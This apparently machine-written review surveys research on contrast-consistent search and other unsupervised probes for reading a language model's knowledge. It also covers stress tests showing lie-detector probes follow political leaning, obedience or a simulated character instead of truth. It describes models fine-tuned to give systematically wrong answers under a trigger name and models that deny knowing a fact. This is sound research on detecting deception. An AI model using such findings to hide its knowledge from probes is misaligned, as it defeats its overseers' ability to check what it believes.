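None of these replies answers the weaker charge, that the three experiments with planted distractors don't show how often CCS fails, because the experimenters chose what to plant and how strongly. They had also tried many other ways of making CCS fail, a number of which produced probes that nobody could interpret, so the proportion of published experiments in which CCS failed would be uninformative too.

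How much this matters depends on which of the critics' claims is meant. After presenting the theorems, Farquhar and colleagues said they would show that CCS "can discover probes for features other than knowledge", and the experiments do show this. In their abstract, they conclude more strongly that existing unsupervised methods "do not discover knowledge" and seem instead to find whatever feature is most prominent. This is defensible as a claim about the mechanism, since prominence explains the methods' successes as well as their failures. It goes beyond the evidence if read as a prediction that the methods will usually give wrong answers, and the results on unaltered IMDb reviews count against that reading.

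The team's forecasts were stronger still. When they announced the paper, they put the probability that CCS would not be directly useful in strategies for aligning AI systems at more than 95%, and gave about 70% for the wider family of unsupervised methods based on consistency. The numbers reflect the distractor experiments, the team's theoretical doubts and their experience with CCS, which they did not present as data. They had begun as enthusiasts who wanted to build a deception detector by comparing what CCS found with what a model claimed, and had spent a long time trying to get it to work well enough. It is reasonable to give their forecasts some weight, but not to treat them as measurements.

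In discussing whether linear probes can express the unwanted features in their theorems, they also argued that the burden of proof was on proponents of CCS, because nobody had shown why such probes should be expected to find knowledge and not many other things. This is a fair response to the theoretical case for CCS but a less persuasive one to the experimental case, because Burns and colleagues did have results on ordinary benchmarks. CCS fell well short of the labelled probe there, but nobody knows how much of the gap is due to distractors and how much to truth being hard to read without labels.

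Marks came closest to making the weaker charge. He accepted that the 2023 work had shown that "sometimes these crazy XOR features really can get in the way", but said he would start to feel better about CCS and other linear probes if such features did not matter for how probes generalise in practice. Testing this requires running the methods on prompts and datasets to which nobody has added a distractor. Farquhar and colleagues did so on a small scale by varying only the instructions in a prompt, and Anthropic reported doing so in 2026 with data such as the political statements.

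## Failures where nobody planted a distractor

Since 2023, researchers have reported several possible failures of contrast-consistent search on data to which nobody had added a distractor. A low score alone does not establish such a failure, because a probe also does badly when the model has no good representation of the answer. The most useful cases are those where someone can identify what the method found instead of the truth.

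### Plain sentences and their negations

The earliest candidate appeared about half a year before the paper by Farquhar and colleagues. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, which has 33 billion parameters and 60 layers. Each contrast pair was a plain sentence and its negation, such as "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The sentences came from existing sets of statements about science and about companies. Burns and colleagues had used short examples to explain CCS but trained their probes on longer prompts such as film reviews.

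The probes consistently reached a low loss, but their accuracy was between 50%, the lowest that the scoring allows, and 57%. These are the results for three layers:

| Layer | Loss | Accuracy | Average score, plain sentences | Average score, negated sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2% | 0.968 | 0.035 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8% | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2% | 0.389 | 0.601 |

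These losses are far below 0.2, the lowest loss a constant score can reach, so the probes had found a feature that satisfied the loss very well. At layers 60 and 56, that feature was negation. The probes gave almost every plain sentence a score near 1 and almost every negated sentence a score near 0. At layer 60, the averaged prediction is therefore about 0.97 for a typical pair, and the probe classifies nearly every plain sentence as true, although only about half are.

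Normalisation is supposed to remove this solution, and Levinstein and Herrmann had subtracted the averages and rescaled the activations as Burns and colleagues did. The solution may have survived because of the type of probe. The figures in the table come from a small neural network with a hidden layer of 100 units, not from a weighted sum. After normalisation, the plain and negated sentences have the same average activations, so no weighted sum can be positive for all the plain sentences and negative for all the negated ones. A network with a hidden layer can use other differences. Suppose each text has two activations, which are (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for plain sentences and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for negated ones. Both groups have the same average and spread, but the network can separate them by checking whether the two signs agree.

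A defender of CCS can therefore say that the standard linear probe could not have made this mistake so completely. But Levinstein and Herrmann report similar outcomes for the other set-ups they tried, and the layer 52 result doesn't depend on negation. The layer 52 probe's scores were close to 0 or 1, so its average of 0.389 means it classified about four in ten plain sentences as true. Its choices were unrelated to whether the sentences were true, and nobody identified what they were based on.

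It is also unclear how well the model's activations separated true statements from false ones. Levinstein and Herrmann trained labelled probes on the same model, using statements about other subjects. These probes classified 81–83% of the plain science statements correctly but only 37–41% of the negated ones. Adding the plain science statements and 550 negated company statements to the training data raised accuracy on the negated science statements to 53–60%. Half of the texts given to CCS were negated, so if even labelled probes struggled with negation, CCS may have had little information about truth to find. Schouten and Bloem later got nearly perfect accuracy from CCS on statements about cities, using a smaller model and activations at an answer word.

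The experiment therefore shows that a probe can have a low loss on simple, unaltered sentences and still be no more accurate than chance. It doesn't show that contrast-consistent search found another feature instead of truth when the model represented truth well.

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that consistency could not isolate truth even in principle. Their example was the property "true and commonly believed", since the probability that a sentence has this property and the probability that it lacks it add up to one. That holds for any property, but CCS compares a sentence with its negation. If a claim is true but few people believe it, neither the claim nor its negation is "true and commonly believed". A probe for the property would score both 0, which gives the highest possible consistency loss. "Believed by most people" is a better example, because it satisfies consistency whenever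 a majority takes a side.

### Three wordings of one prompt

In one test, Farquhar and colleagues changed only the instructions in a prompt. They used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that Lin, Hilton and Evans published in 2021 to catch models repeating common misconceptions. Each prompt contained a question and a proposed answer, randomly true or false, and the two versions in each contrast pair ended in "True" and "False".

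The default prompt had no further instructions. The "literal" prompt began by asking the model to read each question literally, research it carefully, and reply "I have no comment" when in doubt. The "professor" prompt presented the same text as instructions given to a Professor Smith. Lin and colleagues had written this text and found that it improved models' answers. Farquhar and colleagues copied it word for word to test a prompt people might ordinarily use, not one designed to produce a failure.

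On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods did poorly with the default prompt and better with the other two, and PCA and k-means gained the most. In plots of the activations, true and false answers formed no visible groups under the default prompt but were somewhat easier to tell apart under the others. The effect was less consistent on the other models. T5-11B was mostly at chance with every prompt, and on T5-FLAN-XXL the main difference was that k-means did clearly better with the professor prompt.

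This test has no planted distractor like "Banana" and "Shed". The instructions are the same for every question, so normalisation removes their direct contribution to the activations. They can affect a method only by changing how the model represents the proposed answers. The experiment therefore suggests that the salience of truth depends on the prompt, and that an ordinary prompt can leave truth not salient enough for the methods to find. The experiment doesn't show what the methods found instead. For TruthfulQA, an obvious candidate is whether an answer is popular, but checking this would require a second set of labels.

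Farquhar and colleagues concluded that the methods were sensitive to irrelevant aspects of the prompt, since a method that detects knowledge should work whether or not the prompt asks for a literal reading. But asking for a literal reading is arguably relevant, because whether an answer on TruthfulQA is true often depends on taking the question literally, and the instructions had helped models that answered directly. With those instructions, the model may have judged the answers better, and the probes may have picked up the improvement.

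Their other conclusion holds either way. Someone who uses CCS because there are no labels cannot tell which of the three prompts works best, and the argument for the loss gives no reason to prefer one. In their other experiments, on film reviews, passages and topics, the choice of wording had made no major difference. The problem may therefore be confined to questions on which truth is not very salient, but those are also the questions for which people would most want such a method.

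### Maths solutions with an added feature

The political statements that Anthropic reported on in 2026 come from the study by Canavan and colleagues, which identified the competing features. One of the researchers was Fabien Roger, who had re-run CCS in 2023. The team believed that earlier evaluations had been too optimistic because the benchmarks contained no feature more salient than truth. They tested this on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has not been trained to act as an assistant.

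They compared CCS and PCA with several other ways of getting answers without labels for the task. The simplest was to ask the model directly. In a method they call bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, sees those labels in its next prompt, and labels the examples again, several times over. As a form of easy-to-hard generalisation, they also trained a probe with labels on a very easy task, judging which of two numbers is larger, and applied it to the hard task. Other methods combined these approaches or ensembled many probes by adding up their scores. Untrained probes served as a baseline, and methods given the correct labels as a ceiling.

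The researchers gave the probes two advantages that a real user could not. They read the activations from the layer where CCS did best on unaltered maths problems, and scored each unsupervised probe in whichever direction gave the better result.

The first tests used GSM8K, a dataset of school maths problems. Each prompt contained a problem, a correct solution and an incorrect one, followed by the claim that Response 1 was more correct than Response 2. The model or probe had to say whether the claim was true. The researchers then gave one of the two solutions, chosen at random, an extra feature:

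| Added feature | What changed in the prompt | Effect on most methods' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | A professor's answer agrees with one solution | Falls by more than 10 points |
| Punctuation | One solution has extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stays within 5 points |
| Tense | One solution is in the past or future tense | Stays within 2 points |

These features are planted, as Alice's opinion was, so the results do not directly answer the charge. The results are still useful for comparison, because only the added feature changes while the problems, model and methods stay the same. A random change of tense did almost no harm, which counts against the suspicion that experimenters can break these methods by adding any feature they like. It also means that a harmless-looking pattern in a real dataset may be harmless.

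The professor's remark did much more damage, although the prompt worded it casually: "I'm not sure, but a professor said the answer is" followed by a number. The 2023 prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copied. People do write remarks like the professor example when they ask for help, so this distractor is easier to imagine in real data than Alice's, though it is unrealistic for a professor to be wrong about school maths half the time.

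The order may not reflect salience, because Canavan and colleagues inferred salience from the damage itself. The model's familiarity with each feature would also fit the results. Conversations in its training text probably link professors with right answers much more than they link exclamation marks with correct arithmetic.

### Political statements and news comments

For the natural cases, the researchers used datasets in which every text already had two labels. They left the texts unchanged and varied only the question in the prompt.

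LIAR is a collection of statements from PolitiFact, a fact-checking website, each labeled for factual correctness and political leaning. The two labels are uncorrelated. One prompt gave the statement and then the claim "The given statement is politically left-wing". The other prompt used the claim that the statement was factually correct. In both, the contrast pair ended in "True" and "False".

Civil Comments contains readers' comments from a news site, with labels for several kinds of incivility. Here, one prompt claimed that the comment was toxic and the other that it was sexually explicit. The results for both datasets were as follows:

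| Dataset | Prompt asks about | What the methods' answers matched |
|---|---|---|
| LIAR | Political leaning | Political leaning, for all methods |
| LIAR | Factual correctness | Political leaning more than correctness, except for ensembles of PCA probes |
| Civil Comments | Toxicity | Toxicity |
| Civil Comments | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity at least about as much as explicitness, except for bootstrapping |

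The LIAR result is the closest natural counterpart to the banana experiment, with "the statement is left-wing" in place of "the prompt ends in Shed". The statements are political because politicians and commentators made them, not because anyone added politics for the experiment.

People would naturally use a method presented as a truth detector to check whether public statements are correct, but they have no practical need for one that handles reviews ending in "Shed". When the prompt asked about politics, the same methods gave the desired answers.

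The evidence from LIAR is weaker than it first appears, for two reasons. First, a model with 8 billion parameters may not know whether many of the statements are true, because PolitiFact's verdicts often depend on research into a particular figure or vote. Political leaning can usually be read from the wording. If the model represents the facts only faintly, a method that finds the politics has missed a weak signal, which is a less serious failure than missing a strong one. Second, the comparison only checks whether the answers match political leaning more often than correctness. A set of answers that matched political leaning on 60% of statements and correctness on 52% would count as following politics, but it would be mostly noise.

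The easy-to-hard probe complicates the salience explanation. Its scores on LIAR matched political leaning more than correctness, even though it learned its direction from labelled number comparisons, not political statements, and so could not have picked out LIAR's most salient feature. A strong competing feature probably still caused the failure, because political leaning affects the activations along many directions, including the probe's, and the resulting variation was large enough to outweigh whatever the probe measured about truth.

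Civil Comments gives weaker evidence. For some methods, the answers matched both labels about equally, so they followed neither in particular. The labels also overlap in meaning, since readers may well find a sexually explicit comment toxic. Answering a question about explicitness with something closer to toxicity is therefore a less surprising mistake than answering a question about facts with politics.

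The exceptions don't offer a reliable fix. Ensembles of PCA probes avoided the political feature on LIAR but not the toxicity feature on Civil Comments, and bootstrapping did the reverse. Without labels, a user would not know which method to trust on a new dataset.

### Mixed questions and unexpected answers

Another 2026 test produced political answers as a by-product. Canavan and colleagues tested the larger Llama 3.1 70B on a mix of solutions to maths problems and political opinions, such as a claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to liberty. A good method should score correct solutions high, incorrect solutions low, and opinions in between, since opinions have no factual answer.

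To measure this, they calculated how much of the variation in all the scores came from the maths solutions. If every opinion got the same middling score, the figure would be 100%. If opinions got scores as extreme as the maths solutions did, with the same average, it would be 50%. No unsupervised or easy-to-hard method reached 60%, even though some ranked the maths solutions well, so the methods' scores were nearly as confident for opinions as for maths solutions.

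The CCS scores separated the maths from the politics, so CCS had found the source of each text. Similarly, in 2023 the probes on T5-11B learned whether a text was about a company. Bootstrapping instead ended up classifying all the politically liberal answers as correct, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues report in a post about the study. It had resisted the toxicity label on Civil Comments, where the model was smaller.

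The researchers themselves call this mixture unrealistic, and a method can easily find the difference between a sum and an opinion. But the division that sets apart the liberal answers lies within the opinions and would be present in any collection of political texts. Canavan and colleagues also attribute poor results on a dataset of safe and harmful shell commands partly to features such as text length, although the safe and harmful sequences were of similar length.

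### Distractors in ordinary training data

The most recent tests use probes trained with labels rather than CCS, but they show that ordinary data can contain a competing feature that only an artificial test will expose. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined eight published probes for truth, lies or deception on three instruction-trained models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

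One of the probes was trained on simple true and false statements. In each training example, a user asks the model to state a fact, and the researchers fill in a true or false statement as the model's reply. A false reply also fails to do what the user asked, so the true replies are always the obedient ones, though nobody planned this. A probe can therefore fit the labels equally well by learning either truth or obedience.

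To find out which of the two a probe had learned, von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset in which they conflict. The model gets a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets, "(13)", and the wrong one in square brackets, "[11]". They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the probe scored every wrong answer above every correct one.

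On Llama 3.3 70B, the probe trained on simple statements scored 0.105, meaning it ranked the incorrect answer in the correct brackets above the correct answer in the incorrect brackets about nine times in ten. All but one of the other earlier probes also scored below chance, between 0.03 and 0.39. The exception scored 0.956, but in another test it ranked every answer the wrong way round, so its success here is not evidence that it detects truth.

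A second dataset tested whether probes detect truth or likelihood. Models usually assign higher probability to true statements than to false ones, so a probe might learn which text is likely instead of which is true. The prompts made wrong answers more likely by including examples that answered questions incorrectly because a scoring rule rewarded false answers. The probe trained on simple statements scored 1.000, while a probe trained on statements after instructions to be honest or dishonest scored 0.399.

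These test sets are as contrived as the 2023 experiments, since people ordinarily care more about the sum than about the brackets. But the fault they reveal came from the training data, which the probes' builders chose for other reasons. The two features agree on those data, so more tests of the same kind would never have separated them.

Von Klinski and colleagues did not test CCS, so what their findings imply for it is a matter of inference. CCS has no labels to rule out any feature, so it would be surprising if its probes never picked up obedience or likelihood. But they could do so only where these features vary from question to question and the model represents them strongly enough, and someone would have to check this on real prompts.

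### Whether choosing a dataset is like planting a distractor

A defender can object that Canavan and colleagues also chose their datasets to cause trouble for the method. They looked for features already known to cause problems in language models, including flattery, political bias and false cues of toxicity, and then picked datasets in which such a feature was present but unrelated to the label the prompt asked for. In this respect LIAR resembles the banana prompts, whose designers made sure that the distractor agreed with the truth half the time.

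The objection is right that these experiments can't show how often the methods fail, because the researchers chose datasets in which two labels compete and so can't estimate how common such datasets are. They present their work as a stress test and don't claim to have measured a failure rate. They describe some of the datasets as not very realistic, though they consider most of them a significant improvement on earlier ones.

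But choosing a dataset gives researchers less control than planting a distractor. When Farquhar and colleagues wrote "Banana" at the end of a review, they decided what the distractor was, where it appeared and how sharply it divided the texts. With LIAR, the researchers chose only the texts, and how strongly political leaning showed up in the activations depended on the statements and on what the model had learned. The stronger charge, that real texts contain nothing like the planted distractors, is therefore hard to maintain, at least for political statements and small models. Llama 3.1 8B may not have known the facts well, but repeating the experiment with a larger model, or with only the statements that the model judges correctly when asked, would remove much of that doubt.

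The natural cases lend less support to the claim that users would not notice the distractor. Anyone who collects politicians' statements knows that the statements have a political leaning, and could check whether a probe was sorting by it. Politics would have been near the top of Burns's planned list of candidate features. Canavan and colleagues worry about features that people cannot detect, but the ones they tested in LIAR and Civil Comments have names and labels, which the researchers needed to measure them. The unidentified feature at layer 52 in LLaMA 30b is a better example of what they fear, though it comes from data on which even probes trained with labels had trouble.

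The available benchmarks give only a rough idea of how often the methods fail on tasks that weren't designed to make them fail. Schouten and Bloem tested CCS on nine datasets without planted distractors and found that it worked well on five. Nine datasets are too few to estimate a failure rate, and the poor results on the other four may have come from a competing feature, a weak representation of the answer, or an unsuitable prompt. An estimate would require a sample of tasks chosen before anyone had seen the results, a probe trained on labels to show whether the model represented the answer, and checks for other features the method might have followed.

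## A model's own knowledge and the beliefs of characters it simulates

The features that displaced truth in the 2026 datasets, political leaning and toxicity, were properties of the texts. Farquhar and colleagues worried more about the beliefs of people and characters, which a language model may represent because doing so helps it predict what they will write. Their argument doesn't depend on planted distractors, so it would still need an answer if every experiment with Alice, "Banana" and "Shed" were discarded.

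The argument starts by claiming that a powerful model represents what many people and groups believe. Those beliefs obey the same consistency rules as knowledge, since someone who thinks that cats are mammals does not also think that they aren't. A search for features that obey the rules can therefore find somebody's beliefs instead of the model's knowledge. Adding more rules will not help if the beliefs satisfy those too. Varma told Filan that this was "a very fundamental indistinguishability problem", and that he was more pessimistic about it for more powerful models.

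### Whether models represent other people's beliefs

Farquhar and colleagues thought that features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures, superstitions and famous people would all help a model predict internet text. Varma gave the example of a text that opens with a claim that Republicans accept and Democrats reject. The model should then predict more claims of that kind. If the next statement is false but popular with Republicans, it would help the model to represent both that the statement is false and that this speaker would call it true. Varma thought it "totally unclear" which of the two would be more salient.

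Experiments with false-belief stories, in which something changes without a character's knowledge and makes the character's belief false, support a modest version of the claim. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) trained linear probes on two small models reading such stories, and the probes could detect both what the protagonist believed and what an all-knowing observer would believe. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey that covers this work, changing the activations along the probes' directions also changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs, even on tasks the probes weren't trained on. This suggests that the models use the information. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found both perspectives in models that process images or video as well as text.

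In these stories, however, a character's belief follows from what the character has just seen or missed. The argument depends on a model representing broader beliefs, namely a group's settled views on questions the prompt does not discuss. The 2023 team's experiment with political statements might have provided evidence of this, but it was inconclusive.

The probes in the 2024 study generally did better on the observer's view than on the other perspective. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the representation of the observer's view is fairly stable, while that of other people's beliefs shifts with irrelevant changes in wording. These findings offer some support to defenders of CCS, but the researchers trained the probes with labels, so the results don't show which of the two beliefs a method without labels would find.

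### Whether beliefs are as consistent as knowledge

A feature scores well on CCS if it gives a confident answer to every question and the opposite answer to its negation. A character's beliefs pass this test if the character has a firm view on every question in the dataset, but not if it has never considered most of them, because the feature for its opinion should then stay near 50%. The second premise is therefore most likely to hold for simulated experts and partisans on their own subjects.

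Real people also contradict themselves, so stricter consistency rules might exclude the beliefs of simulated people. Filan suggested adding the rule that anyone who believes A, and believes that A implies B, should believe B. But a model's own beliefs might fail such rules too. When the 2023 team announced its paper, it noted that computing coherent probabilities across many statements is extremely demanding, even approximately, and doubted that even a very capable system's probabilities would be mostly coherent.

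Consistency rules can't exclude a character whose beliefs are coherent but wrong. If A and B are true and independent of each other, someone who accepts A, B and "A and B" is consistent, but so is someone who rejects A, accepts B and rejects "A and B". Ten independent statements allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, consistent sets of beliefs, only one of which is entirely correct. Logic and probability constrain how beliefs fit together, so they can't identify the correct set.

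This proves that mistaken but consistent positions exist, much as the theorems about the CCS loss proved that unwanted probes exist, but it doesn't show that a model represents them. The team's best reason to expect that it would is that a capable agent may examine a claim by working out what would follow if it were wrong, and so represent a reasoner almost identical to itself that disagrees only on that claim. Filan said this would amount to "a pretty nice impossibility proof" if the model really represented both. Varma gave the example of an adversary who wants the model to believe a falsehood. To understand the adversary, the model has to work out how the evidence would look if the falsehood were true. Both examples are thought experiments about systems more capable than Chinchilla.

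Even if both premises hold, the conclusion covers only methods that rely on consistency alone. A method could also use differences in how a model stores its beliefs. Varma suggested that truth may have a simpler representation than other agents' beliefs, or that the model may compute it in earlier layers because it must work out the facts before working out what someone believes about them. The team found it moderately plausible that a model stores its own knowledge in some distinctive way, but had tried and failed to think of a way to search for this. The easiest version to test is that a linear probe can read true beliefs but not other agents' beliefs. The false-belief experiments count against it, since linear probes read the characters' beliefs too.

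### Listing the candidates and checking them

The 1,024 consistent positions matter only if a model represents many of them. Burns (2022) had assumed in *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits into a Broader Alignment Scheme* that a model represents only a few, which a user could list and check.

Paul Christiano, who had helped to define the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in 2021, agreed in a comment that rival features were not a big problem if truth had a very simple representation. Reading truth with a linear probe is much simpler than computing answers that merely look true, and he thought stricter consistency checks could easily rule out anything less simple. His argument works well against a probe that would have to compute deceptive answers itself, but less well when the model has already computed a character's beliefs, because these may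 be just as simple to read as the truth.

Farquhar and colleagues doubted that the list would be short. A network can represent more features than it has activations by giving them directions that overlap slightly, which is called superposition, so the number of activations need not limit the number of features. The team accepted that some features might appear only under particular prompts, which is close to what Burns had said about Bill Gates. But if the prompt affects which beliefs the model represents, the list that a given prompt produces may not include the model's own knowledge, which is a problem for Burns's plan.

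The second part of the team's answer is that a short list would still be hard to check. Ten correct labels could pick out one of 1,024 candidates if each label eliminated half of those remaining, but plausible candidates will not divide so evenly. If two of them disagree on one question in a hundred, 20 randomly chosen labelled questions have only an 18% chance of including a disagreement, and it takes about 300 to raise the chance to 95%. If they disagree only on questions that nobody can answer, labels on easier questions cannot distinguish them.

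However, instead of choosing questions at random, a user can look for those on which two candidates disagree, which requires no labels. People could then concentrate on answering those questions. Varma was fairly optimistic about this kind of approach, which would combine consistency checks with labels and collect better labels wherever a probe failed. He expected it to work "pretty well up to some point". That point would come when people could no longer settle the disagreements.

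For questions beyond that point, Burns had proposed checks that need no labels. One was to look for the candidate that stays confident on questions no human can answer, which would separate the model's view from a human one. The 2023 team replied that simulated characters need not be human. A superhuman system might simulate another superhuman system, which would also be confident on those questions. Burns's check for a misaligned character relied on the character keeping track of its own lies, so it would not obviously expose one that is sincerely mistaken, like the near-copy that is wrong on a single point.

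Neither side tested its case on a model with knowledge beyond that of humans. Burns expected a short list based on an intuition about what is useful for predicting text, and the team had no solid evidence of a long one.

### Whether a base model has knowledge of its own

The dispute assumes that a model has knowledge of its own. The commenter who objected to the use of Chinchilla denied that base models do. A base model learns to imitate the processes that produce human text, such as a single author, several editors or a novelist writing a character's lines. On this view, a probe can find only simulations. The closest thing to latent knowledge would be an evidence-weighted summary of human opinion, formed before the model adjusts it to the speaker in the prompt. The commenter would have looked for it about halfway through the layers.

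The commenter did not think that training a model as an assistant would fully solve the problem either. Training would favour a narrower range of characters, mostly helpful and honest ones, but unusual prompts might bring out others, including the assistant's dishonest opposite. The model would still not be a single agent with one well-defined set of beliefs.

If the commenter is right, a probe that tracks Alice's opinion has not missed what Chinchilla itself believes. That does little to defend CCS, because its users want correct answers whatever the source. The team made a similar point about people who only want a system that predicts true things about the world. Simulated characters may disagree about important predictions, and the available labels may not show which is right.

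Another commenter replied that predicting text requires a concept of reality separate from what any speaker believes. In the commenter's example, a mother bakes cookies and her children expect to find them in the kitchen, but the father has secretly eaten them all. A good prediction of the next sentence is that the children find none, despite what they believe. Even fantasy novels keep most ordinary facts, such as water being wet. A model could learn a separate notion of fact for each kind of story, but it would be simpler to keep one concept of reality and treat fiction, lies and mistakes as small departures from it.

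The first commenter withdrew the word "average" and accepted that a large enough model could discover something that no human had written down, if the training text contained enough evidence. The commenter still doubted that the model would store truths in a recognisably different way from common beliefs. A model needs to know what counts as true in Catholic theology or vampire stories, and some truths about the world also apply only in particular circumstances.

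The false-belief experiments support the second commenter's view in the case of stories, since the probes found the facts of a story separately from a character's beliefs about them. They do not show that a model separates real-world facts from what nearly everyone believes about them, a distinction that a user of CCS would need on questions where most people are wrong.

One of the 2023 researchers broadly agreed that base models would contain mostly human-level simulations, but did not find this reassuring, because the team was concerned about agents built on language models. The team had hoped to run CCS on models trained with reinforcement learning and study how coherent beliefs develop as a model becomes more like an agent, but problems with CCS stopped the project before it could do either. The researcher admitted that not testing agents limited the results. He still expected simulated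 knowledge to appear in agents, but had no experiment to show it.

### Models trained to be wrong when Bob is present

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, a separate group, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), built models in which a character's mistaken answers and the correct answers are both known. They fine-tuned eight models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 datasets, producing 96 models. The training rewarded correct answers when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and a particular kind of mistake when the name was "Bob". Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he thinks that 23 + 45 = 78. Asked about capitals, he picks the largest city in the region.

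The main test was whether a probe trained on Alice's questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset would give correct answers to Bob's questions from the hardest quarter. This mimics a case in which people can label only easy questions and the model's answers to hard ones are unreliable.

Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by the share of a gap that they recovered. The bottom of the gap was the AUROC of a probe trained on Bob's answers, which averaged 0.53 on his hard questions. The top was the AUROC of a probe trained on the correct answers in Alice's prompts, 0.87. A probe with an AUROC of 0.79 therefore recovers about three quarters of the gap. These are the averages across the datasets:

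| Probe | Labels | Trained on Alice's easy questions | Trained on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | yes | 75% | – |
| Difference in means on contrast pairs | yes | 72% | – |
| Difference in means, single prompts | yes | 69% | – |
| Logistic regression, single prompts | yes | 68% | – |
| Linear discriminant analysis, single prompts | yes | 60% | – |
| CCS | no | 54% | 15% |
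| PCA on contrast pairs | no | 54% | 36% |

The labelled probes often recovered answers that the model had learned not to give. When Bob was present, a probe trained on the correct answers recovered 98% of the gap, so those answers were still in the activations. The experiments also suggest that Bob's answers remain in the activations outside his own prompts. Probes trained on his answers did not simply switch to the model's output for Alice when applied to her prompts.

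CCS and PCA also worked to some extent after training on Alice's easy questions. They rarely switched to Bob's answers when the name changed, whereas labelled probes sometimes did, especially in the later layers. A CCS or PCA probe's performance on Alice's questions was a good predictor of its performance on Bob's. This is evidence against the idea that unsupervised methods are especially prone to adopting a character's beliefs, but in that setting they were trained only on prompts in which the character was right.

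The last column is a fairer test of an unsupervised method, because a method that needs no labels should be able to train directly on the hard questions and Bob's prompts. Training this way made both methods much worse, and the AUROC of CCS fell from about 0.71 to 0.58. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the methods did not benefit from being unsupervised and that their useful property was a tendency to ignore the character.

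The average score doesn't show what the probes had learned instead, because a probe that followed Bob would have an AUROC of about 0.53 and one that guessed at random would have 0.5. The name itself may have become a distractor, since it varied from question to question as "Banana" and "Shed" had, but the scores are not enough to confirm this.

Varying the prompt wording hurt performance similarly, even without Bob in the training data. On Mistral-7B, Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt format with a random choice from ten or more. CCS trained on Alice's easy questions fell from 67% of the gap to about zero, and PCA fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on the same contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. When every format ended with the question "Is the statement factually correct?", CCS recovered to 52% and PCA to 64%. Varied wording is common in real data, so this result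 is less contrived than the rest of the experiment.

The layers where probes worked best are relevant to Varma's hope that truth comes first. In the middle layers, labelled probes usually reported the correct answer whichever character was in the prompt, while in later layers they sometimes matched the model's output. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommended using the earliest layer where a probe does nearly as well on its training distribution as at any layer. They also trained a detector on the scores that probes at all layers gave Alice's easy questions, and it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of about 0.95. The detector could therefore flag unusual behaviour by the model, but it could not identify the right answer.

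This test is artificial too. The experimenters trained the mistakes into the models, and each Bob follows one simple rule, whereas a real person has many connected beliefs. Their usual training method changes the model only slightly, which might leave its existing knowledge unusually easy to recover. Training all the weights instead lowered the best probe's score from 76% to 69% on the models where they compared the two methods, so the training method explains only part of the result. In several geography datasets, the prompt asks what Bob or Alice *thinks*, so Bob's mistaken answer is arguably the right one.

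The design also can't show whether a probe tracks the model's own knowledge or Alice's beliefs, because Alice is always correct and both kinds of probe would give the same answers. Mallen and colleagues showed that a probe can separate correct answers from the answers a mistaken character would give. Separating the model's knowledge from a well-informed character's beliefs would require questions that the character gets wrong.

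Later testbeds also rely on knowledge that researchers put into the models. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues trained a model to hint at a secret word without saying it (*Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, 2025). In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), they used models that act on a fact, such as the user's gender, but deny knowing it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites the quirky models as evidence that linear probes can recover correct answers when a model's outputs are wrong. This is a fair account of the labelled probes.

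### How confident the researchers were

Some of the simulated-belief argument is now well supported, but its most important steps remain conjecture. The table below lists credences from Burns, Christiano and the 2023 team, with the relevant evidence in the middle column. The team's credences come from a poll of five of its six members, with a single figure where they mostly agreed and a range where they did not.

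| Claim | Evidence | Stated credence |
|---|---|---|
| CCS can find the beliefs of simulated entities | Alice experiments that have other explanations; an inconclusive political experiment | Team: 90–95%, one member 75% |
| CCS will not directly help to align AI systems | Theorems, distractor experiments, the team's experience | Team: over 95% |
| Unsupervised consistency methods in general will not directly help | Mostly conceptual | Team: 70% |
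| A superhuman model will represent truth simply, or will after a modest change | None from superhuman models | Burns: 75–80%; Christiano: better than even |

The simulated-belief argument most directly concerns the first row, where the team was much more confident than its evidence justified, even after the political experiment had lowered its confidence.

The team also said it disagreed with Burns and colleagues on a central point. It saw no evidence that the features CCS had recovered included the model's own knowledge, because a simulated person's beliefs could also match the human labels on the same datasets. Burns had already conceded that his results did not distinguish the model's knowledge from such beliefs.

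That left a forecast about future models, which even the optimists qualified. Most of Burns's 75–80% estimate rested on the possibility that prompting or a change in training would make truth easy to read if it wasn't already. Christiano's estimate applied for some time past human level. He thought the forecast depended on whether reporting the truth is simpler for a model than giving whatever answer its training rewards, and he did not find Burns's argument on that point very convincing.

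## Attempts to fix the methods and what researchers use now

Anyone who wants to run CCS on a current model needs a procedure that keeps the probe from following the wrong feature. Researchers have tried changing how they normalise the activations, which loss they minimise and how many probes they combine. Some have stopped reading activations and instead have the model search for a good set of labels.

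### Normalising each cluster separately

Subtracting the averages of the banana prompts and the shed prompts separately would delete the XOR feature that misled CCS, but only someone who knew about the added words could do it. Laurito and colleagues proposed cluster normalisation, which looks for such groups automatically:

1. Record the activations for both halves of every contrast pair, as CCS does.
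2. Average the two halves of each pair, which leaves one list of numbers per question.
3. Group the questions whose averages lie close together. Laurito and colleagues used a clustering algorithm that works out the number of groups itself and accepts groups as small as five.
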